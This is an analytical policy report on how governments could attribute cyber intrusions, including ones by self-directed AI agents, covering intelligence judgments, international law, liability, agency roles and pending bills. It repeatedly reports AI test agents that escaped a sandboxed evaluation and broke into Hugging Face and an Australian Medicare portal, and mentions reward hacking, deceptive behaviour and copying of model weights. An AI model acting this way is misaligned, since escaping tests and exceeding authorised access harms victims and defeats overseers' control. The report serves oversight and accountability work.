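|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

These terms can leave more doubt than they seem to. In 2023 most of the agencies studying Havana syndrome thought it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible. On this scale, "very unlikely" can mean a chance as high as one in five.

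Confidence levels are separate from likelihood terms such as "probably" and depend partly on the quantity and quality of the sources. For example, an analyst might write that Elbonia probably carried out an intrusion, then add that the agency has low confidence in this judgment because it depends on one informant. The analyst must use two sentences because the directive forbids combining a likelihood and a confidence level in one.

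The two measures still overlap, because poor evidence should usually keep an analyst away from both ends of the likelihood scale. It would make little sense, for example, to be almost certain about Elbonia with low confidence. The directive doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence, so two agencies may use "moderate" for evidence of different quality.

The leading suspect may not be likely to be responsible. Suppose analysts give a foreign state a 50 per cent chance of being responsible, criminals 25 per cent, a self-directed AI 15 per cent and an ordinary fault 10 per cent. The state is at least twice as likely as any other suspect, but the analysts can report only a "roughly even chance" that it was responsible. A minister who hears only the name of the leading suspect could easily miss how uncertain the analysts are.

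Analysts must also assess plausible alternatives, especially unlikely ones that could have serious consequences, such as self-directed AI. They should say what new evidence would change their judgment, such as an AI company finding the victim's address in its agents' records. But the directive does not set a probability at which a government should act. Politicians decide that, within the limits set by the other standards.

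### Accusing a state in public

In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Britain, Russia and China, agreed that accusations against states "should be substantiated". The group added that an attack's apparent origin in a country's territory or computers may not be enough to blame its government. These norms are voluntary and do not specify how much evidence a government should show or to whom.

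Britain and the United States say the law does not require them to publish proof when they name a culprit. Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in a 2016 speech that a state has no legal obligation to reveal its evidence before taking appropriate action. Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, took the same position in 2018. A government can still substantiate an accusation by showing its evidence to allies in private, which protects informants and secret access to foreign networks, but other countries must then decide whether to trust that government.

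The FBI disclosed only part of its evidence when it accused North Korea of the Sony Pictures attack. The attack came to light on 24 November 2014, and the FBI named North Korea on 19 December. It said the malware resembled earlier North Korean malware in its code, encryption and data-deletion methods. It also said that the malware contained internet addresses that had communicated with known North Korean infrastructure, and that the tools resembled those used against South Korean banks and broadcasters in 2013. The FBI said it was withholding other evidence to protect its sources and methods.

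Some security researchers were unconvinced, and in January the FBI's director, James Comey, revealed a little more. He said that the hackers had sometimes failed to hide their real IP addresses, and that only North Koreans used those addresses. This was better evidence than the similarities in the code, because an impostor can copy code, as somebody later did for Olympic Destroyer.

A government now has more reason to publish evidence of who gave the orders. When the FBI accused North Korea of hacking Sony in 2014, North Korea could only deny involvement or blame other hackers. A state accused today can also suggest that a runaway AI agent did it, and most of the evidence the FBI released would not rule that out. Code and servers that match earlier attacks may identify a group's tools, but an agent could be using those tools without the group's approval.

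Nationality could also distort an accusation. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) predicts that there would have been an international crisis if the intruder had been a Chinese company's model. That seems right, but the evidence that the Chinese government had ordered the attack would have been no better than the evidence against the US government, which nobody seriously suspected.

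### Sanctions and criminal charges

On 2 January 2015, two weeks after accusing North Korea of the Sony attack, the United States responded with sanctions on three organisations and ten people. President Obama's order allowed the Treasury to target officials and agents of the North Korean government, so the Treasury did not have to show that any of the ten had helped to hack Sony. Under a rule like this, the government needs to be right about which state was responsible but can be much less certain about what each individual did.

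The European Union's rules for cyber sanctions, adopted in 2019, require member governments to agree unanimously that a person or organisation was responsible for a significant cyberattack from outside the EU, or helped with one. They can then ban people from travelling to the EU and freeze assets. The rules distinguish these sanctions from attributing an attack to a state, so the EU can punish an officer without formally accusing the officer's government.

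People on an EU sanctions list can challenge their listing in court. In Kadi, a 2013 case about terrorism sanctions, the EU's highest court held that a listing needs a "sufficiently solid factual basis". Judges check whether at least one of the stated reasons is detailed, supported by evidence and sufficient to justify the decision. This standard is lower than a criminal court's, but the EU cannot simply tell the judges to trust its intelligence.

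In July 2020 the EU used these rules against Chosun Expo, a North Korean company, partly over the Sony attack. By then much more evidence was public than when the FBI blamed North Korea, less than four weeks after the attack. In September 2018, nearly four years after the hack, US prosecutors had released a complaint of more than 170 pages against Park Jin Hyok, a programmer who had worked for Chosun Expo. It traced the email and social media accounts that the hackers used to prepare their attacks.

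Prosecutors could charge Park with only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe he had committed a crime. To convict him, they would have to prove his guilt to a jury beyond reasonable doubt. North Korea is unlikely to hand him over, so a court may never test the evidence.

### When the law holds a state responsible

A state can respond to an attack with countermeasures, actions that would normally break international law, such as disabling another country's server or suspending a treaty obligation. Countermeasures are lawful only against a state that has broken international law, and only to make that state stop or repair the harm. Egan said international law requires a state to act reasonably but does not require absolute certainty. However, a state that retaliates against the wrong country may be held legally responsible for the countermeasure.

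The International Law Commission (2001) set out two conditions for holding a state responsible. The conduct must be attributable to the state under international law, and it must breach one of the state's obligations. The conduct can be an act, deliberate inaction or neglect.

Attribution is simplest when the culprit is an organ of the state, such as an army or intelligence service. If GRU officers break into a ministry, their conduct is Russia's, even if they exceed their orders. Under Article 8 of the International Law Commission's rules, the conduct of private hackers counts as the state's only if they were acting on its instructions or under its direction or control.

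The International Court of Justice has interpreted "control" strictly. In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and helped them choose targets. The court ruled in 1986 that this support did not make the United States responsible for the Contras' abuses, because nobody had shown that it had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The United States was still responsible for its own conduct, including arming and training the rebels.

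The court confirmed the test in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the genocide at Srebrenica. An international criminal tribunal had used a looser test that required only "overall control" of an armed group, but the court refused to use that test to decide whether a state is responsible for the group's acts.

These rulings make it hard to hold a state responsible for hackers it supports. A government that pays a criminal gang, gives it an AI model and refuses to arrest its members may still not be responsible for every break-in the gang carries out. The victim would need evidence about the particular operation, such as a message from an intelligence officer naming the target. The instructions given to the gang's AI agents could be very useful because they might show who chose the target.

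The court also expects strong evidence. In the Bosnian case it said that charges of exceptional gravity require evidence that is "fully conclusive". It was strict in a less extreme case too. After a mine damaged the American warship *Samuel B. Roberts* in the Persian Gulf in 1988, the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms in response. Other mines found nearby had serial numbers that matched Iranian ones. In 2003 the court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

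Matching malware is evidence much like matching serial numbers. Mandiant's case against Unit 61398 combined such clues with many others and might persuade a government, but a case based on similar code alone would probably fail in front of these judges.

In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, which concerned mines, the International Court of Justice allowed a state to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when another state controlled the territory where the proof lay. That precedent may help a victim government whose best evidence is in a foreign data centre. However, the court can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, so most accusations of hacking never reach it.

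### If nobody gave the order

A self-directed AI causes a different difficulty for each kind of response.

| Response | What the government needs | Difficulty with a self-directed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence judgment | A stated likelihood and the basis for it | None in principle, if analysts consider it |
| Public accusation against a state | Some substantiation, under a voluntary UN norm | The government can name a developer, but may have no state to accuse |
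| EU sanctions | Solid facts linking a person or organisation to a significant attack | An agent cannot travel or own assets, and its developer did not want the attack |
| Criminal conviction | Proof beyond reasonable doubt, usually including intent | Nobody may have intended the break-in |
| Countermeasures | A breach of international law by a state | There may be no state conduct |
| Self-defence | An armed attack | Known break-ins have fallen far short of one |

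States can least easily escape responsibility when they deploy the agent themselves. In *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, Marques (2026) argues that a state is responsible for the reasonably foreseeable effects of its AI systems, whatever it intended. He compares this with the rule that a state is responsible for the acts of officials who ignore their instructions. His example is Stuxnet, which spread beyond its target, as such malware can be expected to do.

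Not all lawyers accept this approach. *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force* reports that most commentators think a state breaks the ban on force only if it meant to use force. The article disagrees, based on how states have behaved. Even if intent is not required, proof of causation is not enough. Verfassungsblog notes that the International Law Commission did not accept factual causation as a basis for state responsibility. If a private company's agent breaks into a foreign ministry, showing that the break-in originated in the company's country is not enough to hold that country responsible.

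Gupta avoids this obstacle by proposing to hold the state to a duty of due diligence, and the International Court of Justice has reasoned similarly. It found that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent the Srebrenica genocide, though it did not attribute the genocide itself to Serbia. In the Corfu Channel case, it held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about mines that Albania must have known about.

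The best objection is that the duty covers only harm a state *knowingly* allows, and there is no sign that the US government knew about the Medicare breach at the time, when even OpenAI did not. Britain also said in 2021 that states had not yet established a binding rule of due diligence for cyberspace. Australia's argument would be stronger if the same thing happened again, because the US government could no longer say that the danger was unknown.

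Self-defence requires an armed attack, and the International Court of Justice judges whether an attack qualifies by its "scale and effects". Many states would accept that a cyberattack qualifies if it kills people or destroys things as a bombing would. The United States and some others also claim a right to use force against armed groups abroad when the host country is unwilling or unable to stop them. A government might try to extend that argument to a runaway AI.

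None of the known intrusions comes close to justifying military force. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents at Hugging Face accessed five customer datasets. Even if an agent shut down hospitals, force would have to be necessary. It would be hard to justify bombing a data centre in a friendly country if its government or the developer could turn the agent off. Bombing would be easier to justify if nobody there were willing or able to act, though an agent that can copy itself elsewhere might survive.

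A plea of necessity may suit an incident with no known culprit better. International law sometimes excuses a state for breaking an obligation when that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The state need not prove that anybody did wrong. For instance, it might disable a foreign server that was about to cut off its electricity. However, the plea is deliberately narrow, and the state must not seriously harm another country's essential interests.

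### Crimes without an intention

US prosecutors would probably turn to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that prosecutors might have a case against a company that tests a highly capable model with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet, because one section of the Act covers someone who "recklessly causes damage".

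The section is harder to apply to OpenAI than it sounds, because it covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without permission and then recklessly causes damage. OpenAI may have been reckless about what its agents would do, but it did not intend them to enter Hugging Face's systems. HSF Kramer finds a similar gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act, under which a person can be reckless about the effects of an act but must know that the act is unauthorised.

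Schneier asks how the July attack differs from the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread out of control in 1988. Robert Morris wrote the worm to enter other people's computers and released it. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he intended the access but did not have to prove he intended the damage. The ruling would therefore help prosecutors if OpenAI had sent its agents to Hugging Face and they had done more harm than expected, but it helps much less when the company wanted the agents to stay inside a test.

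Prosecutors could try to use an agent's own written reasoning as evidence of intent. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, doubts that courts are ready to find intent in something that isn't human, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. Ryan Calo, of the University of Washington, also thinks a criminal case would be unlikely to succeed. He says the company would have to be at least reckless, meaning that it went ahead despite being substantially certain the crime would happen.

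Where intent is hard to prove, governments could create a new offence. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the question of whether releasing a dangerous system negligently or recklessly should be a crime. If it were, prosecutors would have to prove what the company knew about its safeguards, which is easier than proving that it intended to hack somebody.

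### Suing the developer

Civil cases are more promising because the victim can sue for negligence. The victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused foreseeable harm, but does not have to show that anyone intended the attack. The victim usually has to prove only that the claim is more likely true than not.

Anat Lior, of Drexel University, told Axios that courts do not always need to see inside an AI system to find fault. A self-driving car running a red light may be enough. Similarly, if an agent breaks into a ministry from a supposedly sealed test, that might be enough to infer that the test was at fault. Under California's AB 316, a company cannot escape liability by blaming the AI. According to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, the company can still argue that its conduct did not cause the injury or that others share responsibility.

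A developer's best defence is that nobody could have foreseen the attack. Calo thinks OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent, but that later defendants could not. OpenAI's defence is weaker than that suggests, because its staff had seen agents reaching the internet in May. Strict liability would remove this defence, because the developer would pay however careful it had been. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) proposes putting advanced AI in a legal category that American courts have used for activities such as blasting.

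Liability could also affect what evidence survives. A company might keep fewer records if candid ones are likely to help the people suing it. But Cohen and colleagues give companies a reason to keep them, because a written risk assessment made before a test can help show that the company was not reckless. Requiring the records by law would be safer for investigators than relying on companies to keep them voluntarily.

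### California's case against OpenAI

A government can sue even if the victim does not. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company had no plans to take legal action, but California sued anyway. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, and alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safety practices.

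To show that OpenAI misled people, California can compare what the company promised with what its staff did. California should have little trouble proving whose agents attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI has admitted they were its own.

The complaint also says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. OpenAI's admission is good evidence for the number, but it doesn't show how serious the undisclosed cases were. California says OpenAI refused to provide details and answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and published detailed reports, according to the Associated Press.

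For now these are accusations. The complaint makes them "based on information and belief", a legal phrase that lets a plaintiff allege things it has not yet proved. The public nuisance claim may be the harder one. California must show harm to rights the community shares, and OpenAI could reply that the agents attacked particular companies and took little. The state argues that the repeated failures put anyone with a computer on the internet at risk.

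California wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be only $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models might matter more than either sum.

A similar suit would be much harder to bring over an incident with no known cause, because the state would first have to find out whom to sue.

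## Which government bodies investigate, and whether they consider autonomous AI

*United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), a presidential directive known as PPD-41, divides the federal response to a serious cyber incident among three bodies. The FBI leads the investigation, which includes "providing attribution", or working out who caused the incident. The Department of Homeland Security helps the victim repair and protect its systems, work now done by its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) combines what the intelligence agencies know. All three work at the same time, so the victim can get help before the culprit is identified.

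The directive does not mention AI or tell investigators to look for it. The stated reason for choosing the FBI is that serious incidents often involve at least the possibility of a foreign state. But the definition of a cyber incident covers any event on a network that endangers computers or the information on them, with or without an attacker, and the preamble lists malfunction and human error among the dangers. An incident caused by a self-directed AI would therefore fit the definition.

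### How an incident moves through the American system

Suppose an AI agent breaks into the server that publishes American labour statistics, much as one broke into Australia's Medicare portal, and staff find a test file that nobody remembers creating. They report it to CISA, which helps them close the hole, while FBI agents collect the logs and look for similar cases. If the incident is serious enough, the agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a temporary team that can include companies and other parts of government. A serious incident must be likely to cause demonstrable harm, for example to national security, the economy or public confidence. A stray test file might not qualify, and the case could then stay with a few technicians who have no particular reason to contact an AI company.

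The NSA mainly contributes foreign intelligence. It may intercept a foreign officer discussing the break-in, or already be monitoring a server the intruder used. Such intelligence can be excellent evidence against a state, but it helps much less with a self-directed AI, which has no superiors to report to. If the AI belongs to an American company, the relevant records are in the company's own systems. The FBI can demand those records with a warrant or subpoena, whereas the NSA mostly has authority to spy on foreigners.

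The White House coordinates what the public hears. Under its *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), a White House official chairs a Cyber Response Group that agrees on a communications strategy. The group normally includes the FBI, the NSA, the CIA and the State, Treasury and Commerce departments. Most of these have long experience of hostile governments. Commerce is the most likely to suggest AI as the cause, because it houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. A cabinet secretary can still give an opinion on television before the technical work is finished, as Mullin did in November 2026.

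The defense secretary manages incidents on military networks, and the director of national intelligence manages those on intelligence networks. So the FBI would probably have had a supporting role when the NSA lost its classified network that November.

The agency that owns a system decides when to restart it. If the incident affects several agencies or a public service, that agency first receives a written recommendation, with caveats, from the White House budget office and the lead agencies. OpenAI might have benefited from a similar recommendation before it resumed its cyber evaluations in July.

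### What has changed since 2016

CISA has lost roughly a third of its staff since the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*. It never replaced its chief AI officer, and other agencies got access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities, before it did. An industry source told Axios that companies were finding it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with. This could matter a lot in a case involving AI, since OpenAI's agents at both Hugging Face and Medicare were identified through OpenAI's contact with the victims. CISA's acting director has told employees that the agency plans to hire more than 300 people, which would replace some of the losses.

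The United States has also given up the Cyber Safety Review Board, the closest thing it had to an accident investigator for computer networks. The Biden administration set up the board in 2022, with members from government and industry but no power to compel evidence. In a 2024 report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service, the board still blamed avoidable errors by Microsoft and criticised the company for leaving an inaccurate account of the cause on its website for months. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members, who were then examining Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American telephone companies.

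PPD-41 still provides for a review after each coordination group disbands, with a report due within 30 days. But the review covers how the agencies responded, and the report goes to the White House's own Cyber Response Group. This makes it a poor substitute for outside reviewers who can publicly question a company's account of an incident.

A presidential memorandum in the summer of 2026 changed what officials assume when they don't know the culprit. It set up a programme for private companies to carry out cyber operations, under federal control, against foreign criminal groups. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* explains that officials should assume a group is a legitimate target unless the intelligence agencies provide clear intelligence that it is connected to a foreign government.

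This default is risky if a self-directed AI is responsible. A foreign company's runaway agents could look like a foreign gang with no government behind it, just as OpenAI's agents looked to Hugging Face like criminals using an AI tool. An American contractor might then attack the computers of a company that had meant no harm. The memorandum does, however, prohibit operations likely to kill or seriously injure people. Just Security also proposes tamper-proof logs for any AI used in the programme, which would help investigators if a contractor's own agent did something it wasn't meant to do.

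### What the 2026 directives cover

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), it directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers or employs AI agents to obtain data for a crime. Both instructions concern AI directed by a person.

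The order also gives the Treasury a clearinghouse for software flaws, and the NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to need special treatment. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* goes through the order and its companion memorandum agency by agency, and none of the tasks it lists is to investigate an AI that acted without instructions. The NSA's new work could still help indirectly, because its staff will learn how the most capable models behave and might then recognise one in a victim's logs.

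The companion memorandum, NSPM-11, covers AI that the military and intelligence agencies use themselves. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists robust, steerable and controllable systems with clear accountability among the memorandum's aims. The memorandum also rescinds President Biden's 2024 memorandum and orders new policy on AI in national security systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The word "controllable" suggests that its drafters had considered loss of control. But checking that a system is controllable before using it does not provide a procedure for finding out afterwards whether someone lost control of it.

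Another requirement, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to the government, is that no vendor or adversary should be able to disable, degrade or modify a system in use without federal knowledge and approval. This could help investigators, who would know whether the vendor had changed a model shortly before it failed. It could also hinder them if a vendor that noticed its model misbehaving had to wait for permission to stop it.

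NSPM-11 also puts the director of national intelligence in charge of collecting intelligence on foreign AI, according to Horizon. This includes rival countries' models and how those countries use them, so it would help analysts attribute an attack by a state that uses AI agents. It would help less in a case like Medicare, where the agent came from California.

The White House may fill some of these gaps. In October 2026 it announced a "Super Intelligence Force" with a 120-day term, which ends around mid-February 2027. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the force has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability". That area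 is broad enough to include runaway agents, but the force advises on policy and does not investigate incidents.

Outside auditors may be more immediately useful. In September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the task force has since given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor who already knows what records a company keeps could tell investigators what to ask for and whether anything is missing.

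### The NIST and CAISI categories

The scheme that Raunak and Cihon presented for NIST and CAISI in May 2026 lists reward hacking as a malfunction, which is the closest American officials have come to naming self-directed AI. The two bodies plan to update cyber security practices for attacks on AI, and to write separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction, particularly where they threaten national security or public safety.

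The scheme should help a developer whose agent has gone wrong, but it is less useful to a victim who doesn't know that AI was involved. The Medicare breach was a malfunction for OpenAI, but Services Australia was dealing with an intruder on an ordinary server. Nobody had attacked an AI system there, and the agency had no AI of its own to malfunction, so its staff would have had no reason to open either set of guidance.

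CISA's playbook for AI incidents has a similar limit. Its definition of an attack on AI, which Raunak and Cihon adopt, covers threats to an AI system, its data or other systems that depend on it. CISA developed the playbook through two exercises with AI companies in 2024. A useful new exercise would start with an unexplained break-in at an agency that uses no AI, and measure how long it took anyone to contact an AI developer.

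### Britain, Australia and the European Union

Britain divides the relevant expertise between two bodies. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helps victims of serious incidents and assesses who was behind them. The AI Security Institute, in the science and technology department, tests advanced models, including for behaviour that could let them escape human control. It does not study break-ins and cannot compel a company to hand over records.

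In May 2025 the NCSC forecast that fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks were unlikely before 2027. The forecast was about skilled hackers who use AI, and the July 2026 intrusion made it out of date. Until someone revised the forecast, an NCSC team investigating a strange intrusion had little reason to call the institute.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was quicker to recognise the possibility. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, the directorate warned that AI agents could show "unintended or deceptive behaviour" and advised organisations to log what their agents do. The advice was for organisations that use agents, not for investigators looking for an intruder. It also reassured readers that OpenAI's test did not reflect normal conditions. The directorate did not know then that an OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare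 portal five weeks earlier.

Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 provides for a Cyber Incident Review Board to study serious incidents after the response is over, the kind of review that the United States abandoned. The board looks for lessons without assigning blame, and it can require some organisations to produce documents.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds deadlines for developers that sign it, including five days to report a serious cyber security breach. The code counts a model copying its own weights (its parameters) out of the company as such a breach, so it covers at least one thing an AI might do on its own initiative.

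The Act counts an incident as serious only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that reads program files on a statistics server may cause none of these. Lawyers could also dispute whether the duty extends to a prototype the developer has never released.

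In the EU, victims and AI developers report incidents separately. Under a directive called NIS2, hospitals, energy companies and many public bodies must warn national authorities within 24 hours of a significant incident and say, where relevant, whether they suspect an unlawful or malicious act. That question is hard to answer when a self-directed agent may be responsible. Developers report to Brussels instead, and as the Hugging Face case showed, the cause may become clear only when someone compares the two reports.

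A comparable California law, in force since January 2026, generally gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office. Loss of control over a model counts as one only if it causes death or injury, so the Medicare breach would not have qualified on that ground.

| Body | Part in an unexplained incident | Does its published material name self-directed AI? |
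|---|---|---|
| FBI | Investigates and attributes | Not in PPD-41 |
| CISA | Helps the victim recover | The AI playbook's definition covers threats to AI systems |
| ODNI | Coordinates intelligence | Its 2026 task concerns foreign AI |
| NSA | Supplies foreign intelligence | Its 2026 tasks concern assessing and protecting models |
| NIST and CAISI | Write guidance and test models | Partly, by listing reward hacking as a malfunction |
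| NCSC | Helps victims and assesses culprits | Its 2025 forecast concerned hackers who use AI |
| AI Security Institute | Tests models | Yes, as something models might do |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Helps victims and gives advice | Yes, as a risk of using agents |
| EU AI Office | Receives developers' reports | Partly, through the code of practice |

### Which bills would help find a cause

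None of the main AI bills before the US Congress had become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would do the most to help investigators. Its supporters mainly argue that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems, according to a statement from Lieu's office. But the bill would also require large developers to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about them. The department could issue subpoenas and investigate at home and abroad. After a shutdown order, the developer would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, which investigators would need to reconstruct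 what the model did.

The duty to preserve evidence might come too late. It begins only when the department orders it, which the department can do only after determining that a relevant incident occurred. In an unexplained case, investigators need the records to make that determination. They could subpoena the records first, but only if they already suspected a particular company.

The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which means deliberate attempts to find a model's weaknesses. OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face intrusion happened during a structured test. The government could reply that Hugging Face's servers were never part of the test, but Congress should preferably settle the point in the bill's text. Lieu's draft is dated 13 July, the last day of the intrusion and three days before Hugging Face announced it, so the drafters could not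 have had the case in mind.

The bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" also might not cover the Medicare breach, because it depends on an AI pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was doing the research it had been asked to do, by a route nobody had authorised. If the bill had been in force and had covered the breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, 15 days after its security team recorded it and two weeks before the company emailed Australia. The report would have gone to Washington, and American officials would have had to pass it on to Australia.

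The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its three sponsors announced an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Those evaluators could help establish the cause of an incident because they would know the models and the people running them. Testing models before internal use matters because an unreleased prototype took part in the Hugging Face attack. But most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months.

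The MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, would help investigators less. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would rely on independent organisations to check the models. This might keep a dangerous model off the market, and the checks would leave a record of its abilities. But requiring approval before release would not have stopped an unreleased model from escaping a test, and the record would not show what a model had done.

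### A dedicated investigator or the existing bodies

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues for building on existing bodies. It recommends making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks, funding it adequately, involving AI companies in revising CISA's playbooks, and holding regular exercises with companies and non-profit groups. Using existing bodies would be quicker than creating a new agency and would not spread the few available experts more thinly. Horizon describes an urgent shortage of government staff who understand AI security, but it has an interest in saying so because it runs a fellowship to place such people.

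Relying on CAISI is a problem because it might have to investigate its own mistakes. It depends on voluntary agreements for access to companies' models, and the SAFE AI Act would also give it power to limit how those companies develop them. If a model that CAISI had tested later broke into a ministry, CAISI's staff would have a reason to prefer an explanation that didn't involve the model.

Congress dealt with a similar conflict in aviation in 1974, when it separated the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, from the Department of Transportation, whose own rules might have contributed to a crash. The board can compel evidence, and people suing for damages cannot use its reports in court, which gives companies less reason to hide what went wrong. The FBI cannot offer the same reassurance, because prosecutors may use the records a company gives it as evidence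 against that company.

But an AI incident, unlike an aeroplane crash, may not be recognisable at first. An agency with a corrupted database may not know whether AI was involved, and so whether to call an AI investigator. A body that investigates only AI might also tend to blame AI, since its staff would know most about that explanation and its budget would depend on such cases.

It would make more sense to leave the FBI in charge at first, because it can investigate a state, a criminal or a company with equal authority. PPD-41 already allows a coordination group to bring in other agencies, so CAISI's specialists could join without a new law. The White House could also instruct the FBI to ask the main AI developers early on whether their agents had contacted the victim. An independent board with the power to compel evidence could carry out the reviews that Egan and colleagues recommend after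 incidents. If its remit covered every serious cyber incident, the board could investigate without anyone first having to prove that an AI was responsible.

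## Analytic methods and starting probabilities for the hostile-AI explanation

American and British intelligence agencies teach a method for choosing between explanations when evidence is incomplete. It is called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and was developed by the CIA analyst Richards Heuer. Analysts score how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, then favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. In most experiments, ACH has not made people more accurate. It also leaves out each explanation's starting probability, or prior, which is a serious gap when one of the possible culprits is as rare as self-directed AI.

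### ACH on an invented case

Suppose an intruder uses a contractor's stolen password to get into a government research agency over a weekend. The intruder carries out thousands of actions in parallel, far faster than anyone could type, and copies a single folder, which contains unpublished exercises for testing cybersecurity skills. Three weeks later, nobody has demanded a ransom.

*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) sets out the eight steps of Heuer's method. Analysts first list the possible explanations, ideally no more than seven. Here they might list a foreign state, criminals, a self-directed AI and an ordinary fault. "An AI did it" would be a poor entry because it would also cover a state or gang that used AI agents.

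In the second step, the analysts list the evidence, including anything that is missing, such as a ransom demand. In the third, they draw a matrix with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. They work along each row, scoring how well that evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).

| Evidence | State | Criminals | Self-directed AI | Fault |
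|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of parallel actions | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Stolen password | +1 | +2 | +1 | −2 |
| Only the exercises copied | −1 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| No ransom demand | +1 | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| Happened at a weekend | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Total of the minus scores | −1 | −3 | 0 | −4 |

In the fourth step, they delete evidence that fits every explanation equally well, such as the weekend timing, and reconsider their list of explanations. They then add up only the minus scores, and self-directed AI ranks first because it has none.

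The sixth step is to check how much this result depends on a few judgments. The AI explanation leads the state explanation by one point only because the analysts assumed that a state would want more than some exercises. A state rehearsing a larger attack might deliberately take something harmless, and then the two explanations would tie. Finally, the analysts report how likely every explanation is, not just the leading one, and say what future events would show that they were wrong. For example, the same stolen password might turn up in an operation already linked to a state.

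The matrix would produce the same ranking whether self-directed AI caused one incident in five or one in a million.

### Does ACH work?

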